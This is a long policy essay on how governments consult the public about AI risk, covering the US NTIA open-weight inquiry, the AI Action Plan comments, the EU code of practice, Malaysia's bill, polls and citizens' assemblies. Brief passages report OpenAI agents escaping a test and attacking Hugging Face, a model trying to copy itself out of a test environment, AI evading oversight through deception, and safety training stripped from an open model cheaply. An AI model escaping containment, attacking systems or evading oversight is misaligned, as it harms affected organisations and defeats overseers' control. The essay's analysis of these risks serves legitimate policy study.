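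The paper's main example of an AI agent going wrong was a shopping program that orders twelve packages instead of one package of twelve. Officials asked whether people were concerned about agents, when people should be told that an agent is in use, and what its operator should record and disclose. They noted that users might not know how to "challenge or reverse an action", which is a problem of recoverability, though the loss in the shopping example is small. They also wrote that more powerful agents could do more damage to society, and that better monitoring could help establish "the magnitude and likelihood of potential risks". This comes closer to asking about severity and probability than anything in the 2025 questionnaire.

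Catastrophic risk appears only in a description of California's law, which requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Officials asked what Canada could learn from practice elsewhere, so a respondent could have proposed copying that rule. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test, which suggests a Canadian reporting rule would need to cover models in development as well as finished products.

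In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, Geist (2026) used the consultation to ask for a new law. He wanted companies to publish their safety policies, including when they would escalate a dangerous case, an idea he had first raised after Tumbler Ridge. He also wanted them to disclose the works in their training data and how often the authorities demanded information about users. He argued that the government's privacy bill was unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent before 2030.

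Other respondents disagreed about how far any duty should go. The Canadian Bar Association's *Advancing AI transparency* argued for rules proportionate to risk and against labelling every use of AI. OpenMedia (2026), a digital rights group, warned of destructive consequences if Canada left companies with unchecked power over AI. No official summary of the responses seems to have appeared by early December. ISED took about three months to publish its summary of the 2025 consultation, and at that pace this one would appear in late December.

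## How have the United States, the European Union and Malaysia handled the same disagreement?

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful open-weight models, whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download. The department gave the job to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy. Twenty months before Canada's consultation, the NTIA asked about severity, probability, timing and recoverability, though only for open-weight models.

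### Fifty-two questions about open-weight models

NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, appeared in February 2024 and gave people about a month to reply. Officials asked how the risks of open models compared with those of closed ones, and which risks were most severe and most likely. They also asked how long an open model usually took to match a closed one, and whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, and if so, how reliably and at what cost.

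NTIA (2024) received 332 written comments. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, removed duplicates and counted 326, of which 241 came from individuals, 30 from firms, 25 from think tanks and research groups, 17 from non-profits and nine from trade associations. Most respondents supported open models, though many also described risks. Few answered more than one or two of the 52 questions, so each question received far fewer than 326 answers.

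The question about catching up mattered because officials who find a dangerous ability in a closed model, which its developer keeps on its own computers, have until an open model matches it to decide what to do. NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), quotes quite different estimates of that period in its endnotes. The Center for AI Policy put it at about 18 months, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought it had shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten. Meta replied that nobody could give a general estimate. EleutherAI, another developer of open models, thought it depended mainly on funding, which a handful of rich backers could withdraw at any time.

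### Marginal risk

Officials judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond what already exists. A risk counted only if it was greater with open models than with closed ones, greater than with smaller AI models or other technology such as search engines, and greater than with the open models already in circulation. The third condition applied mainly to proposals for restricting release, since nobody can recall the existing models.

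Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people a year commit a certain fraud with ordinary software, 150 would do so with the best closed model, and 180 with a new open one. The marginal risk of the open model is 30 frauds, because the other 150 would happen anyway. Counting only the additional frauds keeps a government from blaming open models for crimes that a closed model makes just as easy.

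But the baseline rises as AI improves. If the best closed model a year later led to 200 frauds and the newest open one to 230, the marginal risk would still be 30, although the total number of frauds had grown by 50. A government that considered only marginal risk could approve every release and still see far more fraud. NTIA anticipated part of this problem. It added that the existence of other unsafe systems did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that closed models needed managing too.

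The table gives NTIA's conclusions in July 2024.

| Harm | Extra risk from open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent | Higher than with closed models or older tools |
| Political deepfakes | Perhaps no large increase, since closed models can make them too |
| Disinformation | Assessments differed |
| Cyber attacks | Unclear; in the near term, perhaps greatest for phishing and similar tricks |
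| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None from existing models beyond what the internet offers; possible from future ones |
| Evading human control | Too early to discuss in depth |

NTIA's clearest evidence was of an ongoing harm. People were already using open models to make abusive images faster than the police and online platforms could deal with them. One of these models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, had 860 million parameters, but Biden's order covered only models with at least tens of billions. Restricting large models would therefore have done almost nothing about this harm.

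The evidence on weapons seems to have gone out of date quickly, since several companies added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. Developers can't rely on such safeguards in an open model. NTIA cited researchers who had removed the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200.

Loss of control got the least attention. The legal definition of the models under review included those that could evade human oversight through deception, but officials wrote in an endnote that AI agents were at too early a stage to discuss meaningfully.

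### Monitoring instead of restricting

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of model weights, monitoring the risks and preparing to respond, or accepting and even promoting openness. It chose monitoring. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* states that the government should not restrict the release of weights "at this time" but should keep the option to do so for some future models.

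Officials decided this mainly because they thought the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were necessary or that they never would be. They also thought that a restriction would slow safety research by outsiders and might push talent abroad, and that foreign developers could publish equally dangerous models anyway. Some commenters also argued that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as free speech.

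Under the plan, the government would gather evidence, partly by auditing closed models that were ahead of the open ones. It would then compare that evidence with thresholds for each risk, and restrict access or take other measures if a model crossed one. This is a form of "if-then" commitment, except that NTIA left the thresholds to be set later.

The obvious difficulty with the plan is that the release of weights, as NTIA wrote, "cannot feasibly be reversed". NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a model's release, and that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. The plan would therefore work only if officials could act between the release of a closed model and the release of its open equivalent. If that gap is eight months, as Stability AI's lower figure suggests, and a new rule takes a year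 (a hypothetical figure), the rule comes four months too late.

Arrow and Fisher used the value of learning to argue for delaying irreversible steps, whereas NTIA used it to argue against delay, because a ban on publishing model weights would limit what researchers and regulators could learn. NTIA's argument is persuasive for a model whose worst plausible harm is modest. But if a model might help someone start a pandemic, outside researchers could first study it under controlled access, which NTIA discussed as one form of restriction.

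The endnotes of NTIA's report quote many comments by name, including 17 in a single note on marginal risk, so Aaronson's complaint that the report included no details of the public response goes too far. But NTIA did not count how many people held each view, and it quoted far more organisations than individuals, although individuals had sent three-quarters of the comments.

The report also contains few, if any, ideas that clearly came from the comments. While the consultation was open, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said the agency had already learned to focus on marginal risk and to treat openness as a matter of degree. Both ideas were in the request for comment, so respondents did not introduce them, though they may have persuaded officials to rely on them more heavily.

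### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and asked for a new plan within 180 days. This time the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy ran the consultation, from 6 February to 15 March. Officials asked which "priority actions" the plan should include, according to NITRD, the federal research-coordination programme that helped run the consultation. ML Strategies, a law firm's consultancy, described the request as open-ended, with data centres, chips, open-source development and procurement among the suggested topics.

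Respondents could therefore write about any harm, but were not asked to separate its severity from its probability. Trump had also ordered the plan to strengthen American leadership and to keep burdensome requirements from holding companies back, so anyone who wanted new requirements had to argue against the plan's purpose.

In April 2025, the White House announced that the replies had been published (*American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan*, 2025). NITRD's official total is 10,068. Within days, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, had used AI to sort the replies. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that 9,313 came from individuals and that about 95% of those concerned copyright, with many addressing its effects on artists. That is roughly 8,800 comments, or seven in eight of all those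 received.

IFP called over 90% of the individual comments extremely short and "non-substantive". It focused on 721 submissions from organisations, which contained 4,784 recommendations. This makes sense for finding detailed proposals, but even a short comment can request a specific policy, such as an artist writing only that companies should pay before training on her work.

| Topic | Recommendations |
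|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 |
| Security | 721 |
| Talent and education | 662 |
| Evidence of risks | 605 |
| Government procurement | 476 |
| Basic science | 462 |
| Export controls | 194 |
| Open-source AI | 156 |

These are some of IFP's 20 topics, and a recommendation could count under several. About one in eight recommendations concerned evidence of risks, including standard tests, incident reports, research into how models work, and government responses triggered by particular findings. Frontier companies, which knew the most about the most advanced models, tended to avoid this topic, along with ethics and civil rights, and wrote more about infrastructure and deregulation.

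IFP's topics don't show which harms worried people most. A proposal to test chatbots for bias and one to test whether they would help with bioweapons could both count as "evidence of risks". Academic studies such as *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) have compared the comments by type of respondent. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that businesses favoured light rules, while civil society groups stressed reducing risks.

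The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by staff of an association for privacy professionals, compared it with the 755 comments that did not come from individuals. The plan matched common requests for AI education and retraining, data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and industry. It left out other common requests for copyright guidance, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses.

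Copyright drew by far the most comments, but the plan does not mention it. Trump addressed it in the speech that launched the plan, arguing that enforcement should not hold back innovation. Officials were not bound by the number of comments, and thousands of short messages from artists may reflect a well-organised campaign. But officials could have explained in the plan why they disagreed.

Some priorities seem to have come from the administration itself. Few organisations had written about "woke AI", yet it became a major theme, and the plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when allocating certain funds. The plan also supported research into how AI systems work, so that people can control them better. This research could reduce catastrophic risk and overlaps with the recommendations IFP found, though nobody has shown that the comments prompted the plan's support for it.

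### Early access to models, with few public details

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. In principle, this fills a gap in NTIA's plan by letting officials find a dangerous ability before the public has the model. Officials could run tests in 30 days, but they would have very little time to write a rule.

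The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

Outsiders can read all 10,068 comments on the Action Plan, which has no legal force. They know much less about the framework, which may affect whether and when a model reaches the public. The Information reported in early November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The government has good reason to keep some test results secret, such as instructions for an attack, but less reason to withhold the general rules, including what officials test for and how dangerous a model must be before they object. Without those rules, outsiders can't tell how the government weighs a severe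 but unlikely harm against a milder and more common one.

### How Europe wrote its code of practice

The European Union consulted after passing a law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. These duties normally apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Australian officials suggested the same threshold, among others, a few weeks after the Act took effect.

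Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from one model to thousands of products built on it. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, so it could cover both an engineered pandemic and discrimination against millions of job applicants.

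The European Commission's AI Office asked for views between 30 July and 18 September 2024 and received almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 participants then joined the drafting process. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each, and finished in July 2025. Participants could therefore check whether a new draft reflected their objections and raise them again if it did not, whereas respondents in Canada and Australia had only a single questionnaire.

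The drafts also show changes to the list of systemic risks that a summary might have left out. The first draft listed six types: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automation of AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a list of further risks that companies only had to consider. The final code treats the automation of AI research as a capability that may lead to a systemic risk, rather than as a risk in its own right.

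Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act objected that the third draft made protection of fundamental rights and democracy largely optional. The final version partly addressed this objection by requiring companies to examine possible risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, and to decide which are systemic for their model. A company can therefore conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk. The other four types of risk from the first draft always count as systemic, so a company can't exclude biological weapons.

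The successive drafts of the code are better evidence that catastrophic harms can displace present-day ones than most of what critics cite, because they show it happening within one document. The change can be defended under the act's definition, because simple programs can discriminate too, so the risk of discrimination is not obviously specific to the most advanced models. The act deals with that risk through its separate rules for high-risk uses. But those rules have been delayed until December 2027, which makes the change in the code worse for the people they were meant to protect.

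### Four dimensions in one text

The code turns all four dimensions into work for companies. The table compares it with the two American requests.

| | US open-weight inquiry, 2024 | US Action Plan request, 2025 | EU code of practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Asked which risks were most severe | Left to respondents | Companies estimate it for each systemic risk |
| Probability | Asked which risks were most likely | Left to respondents | Companies estimate it for each systemic risk |
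| Timing | Asked how soon open models match closed ones | Left to respondents | Companies estimate when their models will reach a higher tier of risk |
| Recoverability | Asked whether anyone could regain control of released weights | Left to respondents | Companies consider whether harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse |

Under the code, a harm is also more likely to count as systemic if it could develop faster than people can respond. Companies must report serious incidents within two days if they involve a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days if they involve a death.

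The estimates may be numbers or descriptions, so one company could report a 1-in-1,000 chance and another a "low" one. Each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the AI Office. European officials have therefore avoided saying how much risk is too much, a gap that British MPs put first on their list. But the AI Office can read each company's reasoning and challenge it.

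Companies objected too. Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Dozens of European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act's main obligations, though Mistral later signed the code. These firms thought the rules too burdensome, whereas the MEPs had thought the text too weak on fundamental rights.

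Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but those that don't must show in some other way that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act, which have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

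These powers are much stronger than anything Britain, Australia or Canada has adopted for frontier models. But an order to withdraw an open-weight model would not delete copies already in circulation, so the assessment before release matters most for those models.

### Malaysia's AI Governance Bill

Malaysia consulted on an AI Governance Bill from 10 to 31 July 2026. The bill would cover AI systems throughout their life cycle (Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill*, 2026). It would create a central AI authority, national principles and duties that rise with the level of risk, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026). The consultation paper also proposed a system for reporting incidents and a sandbox for trials (AmCham Malaysia's *Public Consultation Paper Issued for Proposed Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Bill*, 2026). Ministers have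 mostly described the harms in general terms. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, mentioned threats to digital infrastructure and harmful online content (The Star's *AI Governance Bill imminent*, 2025). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim promised special attention to citizens' rights and moral questions, and suggested that Western countries tend to concentrate on technical matters (The Sun Daily's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability*, 2026). A deputy minister told parliament that developers and organisations using AI would have a legal duty of care to prevent harm (The Sun's *Malaysia’s AI bill to introduce statutory duty of care for developers*). That duty could apply to both a faulty medical program and a dangerous frontier model, but its effect will depend on how the bill defines the levels of risk. The responses to the consultation are still being processed, according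 to Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Office closes consultation on AI Governance Bill* (2026).

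## Who answers, and do they speak for the public?

Once Malaysia's officials have processed the responses, they will know what the respondents think, but not what most Malaysians think. Anyone may answer an open consultation, and people with strong feelings are more likely to bother. Suppose that a country has 10 million adults and 1 million of them are very worried about AI. If 1 in 200 of the very worried reply, and 1 in 3,000 of everyone else, officials will receive 5,000 replies from the very worried and 3,000 from the rest. The very worried are 10% of the public but 63% of the respondents. (All these figures are invented.)

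More replies don't fix this. If everyone became twice as likely to reply, officials would have 16,000 replies and the same 63%. A random sample of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, is therefore a better guide to national opinion than the 11,300 people and organisations that answered Canada's consultation.

### Who has the time and expertise

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments sent to 44 American federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. The comments cover regulations of all kinds, but they show how differently people and organisations use the same process. Industry's main concern was economic in 63% of cases, and law firms' was legal in 67%. Trade unions wrote most about safety. Individuals, the most numerous group, wrote about the environment, health, fairness and many other subjects. Scientific evidence was their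 main concern in only 0.2% of cases, compared with 15% for industry.

Agencies have legal reasons to answer arguments about costs and their own powers, so an organisation that can pay economists and lawyers has an advantage even when heavily outnumbered. Spangher and colleagues see their figures as support for an older theory that well-resourced groups dominate rulemaking in this way. The figures show that these groups write in the terms agencies must address, but this alone doesn't prove they win more often.

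### Campaigns and counts

In a mass comment campaign, an organisation gives its supporters a template, and thousands of them submit it with few or no changes. A single 2017 proceeding on internet regulation drew about 25 million comments, more than half of all the comments in the collection, and many came from campaigns. The people who submit copies of a letter may all sincerely agree with it, but the copies contain only one argument.

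Marcum and Paine (2026) write in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that American law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Both used to handle public comments as federal officials, and they warn that a high total can hide the few comments that would help improve a rule.

The total may also be wrong. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the main American website for comments, could say it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one proposal, where the count jumped from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on proposed rules for federal grants, but the true number was about 164,000.

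### Comments that language models help to write

Writing a persuasive submission used to take effort and some knowledge of the subject. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts? The role of large language models in public commenting*, asked people to draft comments with and without help from a language model. The model made writing easier at every level of education, and reviewers rated the assisted comments higher, but it did not improve people's understanding of the policy. Such help could allow someone with a real grievance and little schooling to be heard, but officials can no longer assume that a well-written comment comes from someone who understands the proposal.

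It is hard to establish how often this happens in real consultations. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, found 84 surges in demand for government services that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. Some were in public comments on environmental assessments in Germany, local development plans in Britain and the national energy plan in Japan. Officials dismissed some German and Japanese responses in batches, and Japan also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. But some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed, and Schmitz and colleagues say their method can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

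One suspicious case comes from southern California, where an air quality agency proposed a rule in 2025 to encourage people to buy heat pumps instead of gas heaters. The agency received about 20,000 comments against it, and its director got an email thanking him for his "opposition", according to *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). Staff contacted roughly 175 of the apparent senders. Five answered, and three said they had not sent a comment, Planning Magazine reports. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were fake. They also don't show who or what wrote the comments, since a person can forge one without AI, and someone who really opposes the rule can send one that AI wrote.

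The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that detection software classed 91% of 144 comments from two American telecommunications proceedings as fully human, and only two comments as fully machine-written. Most of the 144 came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. A company that sells such software flagged about 30% of the comments it checked from a consultation on student finance, which may have attracted a different kind of respondent. Both results depend on how accurate the software is.

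If people let a model decide what to say as well as how to say it, the content may change too. Spangher and colleagues asked five models to comment on proposals from 558 American rulemakings. In most tests, only 18–30% of the models' points matched one a person had made. The table compares GPT-5 mini's points with people's, except in the last row, which covers the models generally.

| Type of point | People | Language models |
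|---|---|---|
| About procedure | 16% | 60% |
| About right and wrong | 27% | 5% |
| From personal experience | 6% | 1% |
| Opposed to the proposal | 30% | 5% |

Much stronger models have since appeared, and a real user would often tell the model what to argue. Still, the table suggests that a consultation on AI could lose personal experience, which is some of the best evidence of ongoing harm, and that a person who thinks a technology should not exist might end up submitting a polite request for clearer procedures.

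Governments could make people prove their identity before commenting, which would make it harder to submit thousands of fake replies. But extra steps put off people who are poor or less confident online, and these people already have the least influence.

### What a self-selected reply can still supply

The value of an argument or a fact doesn't depend on how many people send it. An engineer who reports that a model tried to copy itself out of a test environment has given officials a reason to investigate, even if 10,000 other respondents have seen nothing similar. American officials received just 332 comments, but these included several estimates of how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones, which were useful to them whether or not the respondents resembled the public.

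Some individuals also contribute expertise. Spangher and colleagues classed about 30% of comments as technical, including nearly one in ten of those from individuals. Submissions can also establish that a harm exists. One well-documented case of a person losing benefits because of a faulty algorithm proves that this can happen, but even many such cases would not show how common it is.

A lack of replies is harder to interpret. A rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision, and so would have no reason to answer a consultation about it. Nobody can report experiencing a catastrophe that has not happened. Officials who rank harms by the number of replies will therefore tend to prioritise visible harms with organised victims.

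### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

To find out what the public thinks, governments need a representative survey. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of American adults chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The pollster's summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), reports that eight in ten thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Respondents could call both important, and most evidently did, so the poll gives little support to the idea that fear of losing control reduces worry about jobs.

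Other pollsters got similar answers about speed. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported that 63% said in February that AI was advancing too quickly, while only 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% chose "not sure". People who are unsure may therefore pick "about right" when a poll doesn't offer "not sure", although opinion could also have shifted between February and the autumn. YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought AI was moving too quickly.

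However, liberals and conservatives may now differ more in how worried they are about extinction. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. The figures are now 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Surveys have a milder version of the self-selection problem, because people can ignore the invitation. Only about one in ten answered the Swiss survey on AI, and the organisers thought the technical subject had put some people off. Pollsters can give more weight to groups that reply less often, such as young men, but they can't fully correct for the people in each group who didn't reply because AI bores or confuses them.

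### How the question changes the worry

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". People with very different estimates of the probability could have given that answer. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The share who fear a catastrophe could be higher than 33%, because the 52% may include people worried about, for example, a terrorist using AI to engineer a pathogen.

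In early 2024, the University of Queensland and the research group Ready Research surveyed 1,141 Australian adults about AI. Eight in ten agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But when respondents had to pick three priorities for their own government, preventing extinction was one of several options that at least a quarter chose. The most popular option was preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes", a phrase broad enough to cover a fatal accident with a self-driving car.

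| Survey | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2024 | Should preventing extinction from AI be a global priority? | 8 in 10 agreed |
| Australia, 2024 | Choose three priorities for the government | At least 1 in 4 chose preventing extinction |
| Australia, 2024 | How likely is AI to cause extinction within 50 years? | About 1 in 3 said at least "moderately likely" |
| Switzerland, 2025 | How concerned are you that AI may become too powerful or uncontrollable? | 63% very or extremely |
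| Switzerland, 2025 | Choose up to two priorities for AI policy | About 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI |
| United States, 2026 | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |

In both Australia and Switzerland, support for acting on extreme risks fell when people had to choose between priorities. Respondents can agree that something matters without giving up anything else, but ministers have to choose, so the lower figures are more useful to them. Even the questions that required a choice did not tell people what each policy would cost. The Australian survey was funded by the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard extinction from AI as an urgent problem, which is another reason to read its wording closely.

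Some polls, such as Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026), let people answer in their own words. People tend to write what first comes to mind, so an open question may understate a fear they hold but seldom think about.

Headlines add a further distortion. Three articles from September 2026 appear to describe the same Politico poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a "moderate risk". Common Dreams' headline was stronger, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore's (2026) was stronger still, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, though a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

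Writing poll questions with an opponent is one way to reduce slant. In 2024, AIPI, an institute that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, did this with an economist who opposed SB1047, a Californian bill on the subject. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* (2024) reports the result. Joint drafting doesn't make the wording perfect, but it makes the answers harder to dismiss as the product of biased questions.

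Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks separately. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely but more damaging than risks such as economic instability or loss of privacy. Voters gave higher ratings than researchers for both likelihood and impact. The researchers were self-selected from the 8,000 who received an invitation.

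Rating likelihood and impact separately helps officials see what a disagreement is about. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that groups that differ over likelihood need better evidence about what would cause the harm, while groups that differ over impact need to study its consequences.

### What happens when people have time to think

Most poll respondents answer within seconds. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, participants read balanced briefings and discuss the issues before answering the questions again. Their opinions can change a great deal. In an example unrelated to AI, support among Democrats for a government-funded savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21% after they discussed its cost (Colorado Politics, 2026).

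Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll on AI in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people. A scandal in the news could change everyone's opinions during the exercise, so only a difference between participants and controls would suggest that deliberation had an effect. With 52 people, the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points, so only large changes would be detectable in the Colorado results.

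Participants discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that help to make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. The law does not deal with generative AI, so catastrophic risk from frontier models was outside the scope of the discussion. A separate Stanford University forum the next month came closer to that subject. In it, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. Meta, Microsoft and other companies helped organise the forum, which asked how firms should develop and deploy agents. That question leaves less room for people who think firms shouldn't develop or deploy them.

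The Swiss citizens' assembly of November 2025 produced recommendations instead of percentages. The organisers chose its 40 members from survey respondents who were willing to give up four days. About 49% of these volunteers had a degree, compared with 44% of all respondents, and fewer were on the political right. The organisers weighted the final draw to correct for this, which brought the share of graduates down to 37.5%. But they could balance the group only on traits they had measured, and many people probably volunteered because they were interested in AI.

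Members spent the first weekend learning about AI and listing issues. On the second weekend, they chose five issues and voted on proposals, including a tax on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, an independent body to audit AI, and a task force against cybercrime.

None of the 20 proposals deals with extinction or a mass-casualty disaster, even though 63% of the people surveyed beforehand were very worried about uncontrollable AI. The closest is a passage in the preamble, where members object to AI making decisions in their place and ask for limits on how far it can decide by itself. Members may have concluded that other problems were more urgent, or they may have heard little about catastrophic risk. The speakers' listed topics included the history of AI, the resources it needs, data security and regulation, but not catastrophic risk.

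In the exit survey, members reported a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant change. They may have changed their views because they learned more about AI, or because they learned about it from enthusiasts. The main expert speaker worked for the EPFL AI Center, which organised and helped to fund the assembly, and one proposal is for lasting funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people can't easily notice which subjects a fair-minded speaker has left out.

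### What should citizens decide?

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies can say what a society values and how much risk it will accept in return, as France's climate convention did when it weighed ways of cutting emissions against social justice. They can also judge afterwards whether officials and companies behaved properly. But Xiyue argues that they should not diagnose technical incidents, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. They also cannot run an emergency, though they could settle in advance what officials may do in one. For example, an assembly might decide that ministers may shut a data centre for up to three days without a court order.

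This would give assemblies a task that governments have avoided. British MPs complained that nobody had defined an acceptable level of risk from AI, and under the European code, companies propose their own. Engineers can estimate the chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people, but their training gives them no special authority to say what chance is worth taking for better medicines.

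The line between technical questions and questions of value is less clear than Xiyue's division suggests. Whether a runaway agent counts as "loss of control" depends partly on whether the definition includes incidents that people quickly fix, and that is a choice about what deserves alarm. Citizens could help choose the definition, and engineers could then say whether an incident meets it.

Members would also depend on experts for the probabilities, and experts disagree. If the organisers present a single estimate, they largely determine the answer. They could instead ask what the government should do if the yearly chance of a disaster were 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, so that the answers would remain useful when the estimates changed. A harder problem, which no method of drawing lots in Switzerland can fix, is that a disaster might kill people in countries that had no seat in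 the assembly.

### Which method suits which dimension

Consultations, surveys and assemblies can each help with part of the decision, but they do not measure how likely a catastrophe is. Governments need tests, incident data and expert elicitation for that.

| | Open consultation | Representative survey | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Accounts of harms, including some that officials had missed | How bad the public thinks each harm would be | Which harms people most want to avoid after hearing the evidence |
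| Probability | Data and reasoning that experts can check | How likely the public thinks a harm is | How much risk people would accept |
| Timing | Early warnings from those who work with the technology | Whether people think AI is moving too fast | Whether to act before the evidence is conclusive |
| Recoverability | What victims could and could not put right | How many people would accept a delay to avoid permanent damage | How much benefit people would give up to keep a choice open |

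A good survey question on recoverability would describe a model that might speed up medical research but that nobody could recall after its release, and ask how many months, if any, the developer should have to wait before releasing it. "Should companies delay dangerous models?" would be too easy to say yes to.

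## When do answers to a consultation change policy?

A submission with a good argument or a new fact changes policy only if someone in government acts on it. It may put a subject on the agenda or keep one off, lead officials to rewrite a definition or a clause, or show ministers how much opposition they face. Ministers can also use submissions to justify a decision they have already made, in which case the consultation affects how they present the policy but not its content.

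Much of the agenda is set before there is a proposal to comment on. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) describes research on 36 Transportation Department rules and almost 500 comments. Groups that commented before the department published a draft seemed to influence its contents and to stop some rules they did not want. Yackee also surveyed early participants for *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012) and concluded that off-the-record conversations with officials appeared to have the same two effects.

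*When Will They Listen?*, a paper on American rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests for a different policy significantly less often. This suggests that a request to clarify what "serious incident" means is more likely to succeed than a request to ban open-weight models.

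Public opposition occasionally leads an agency to back down. In 2014, the US Federal Communications Commission proposed letting internet providers sell faster access, then changed its plan after huge comment campaigns opposed it. Balla, Beck and colleagues, in *Lost in the Flood?*, cite this as one of a few documented successes for such campaigns.

| Route | Evidence that would show it | Why the evidence might mislead |
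|---|---|---|
| Setting or blocking the agenda | Internal papers in which officials take up or drop a subject after a submission | A blocked proposal may leave no papers |
| Changing a definition or clause | Successive drafts, with a reason for each change | Someone may have made the same point in private |
| Revealing opposition | Briefings on who objects, followed by a compromise | Ministers may have had other reasons to compromise |
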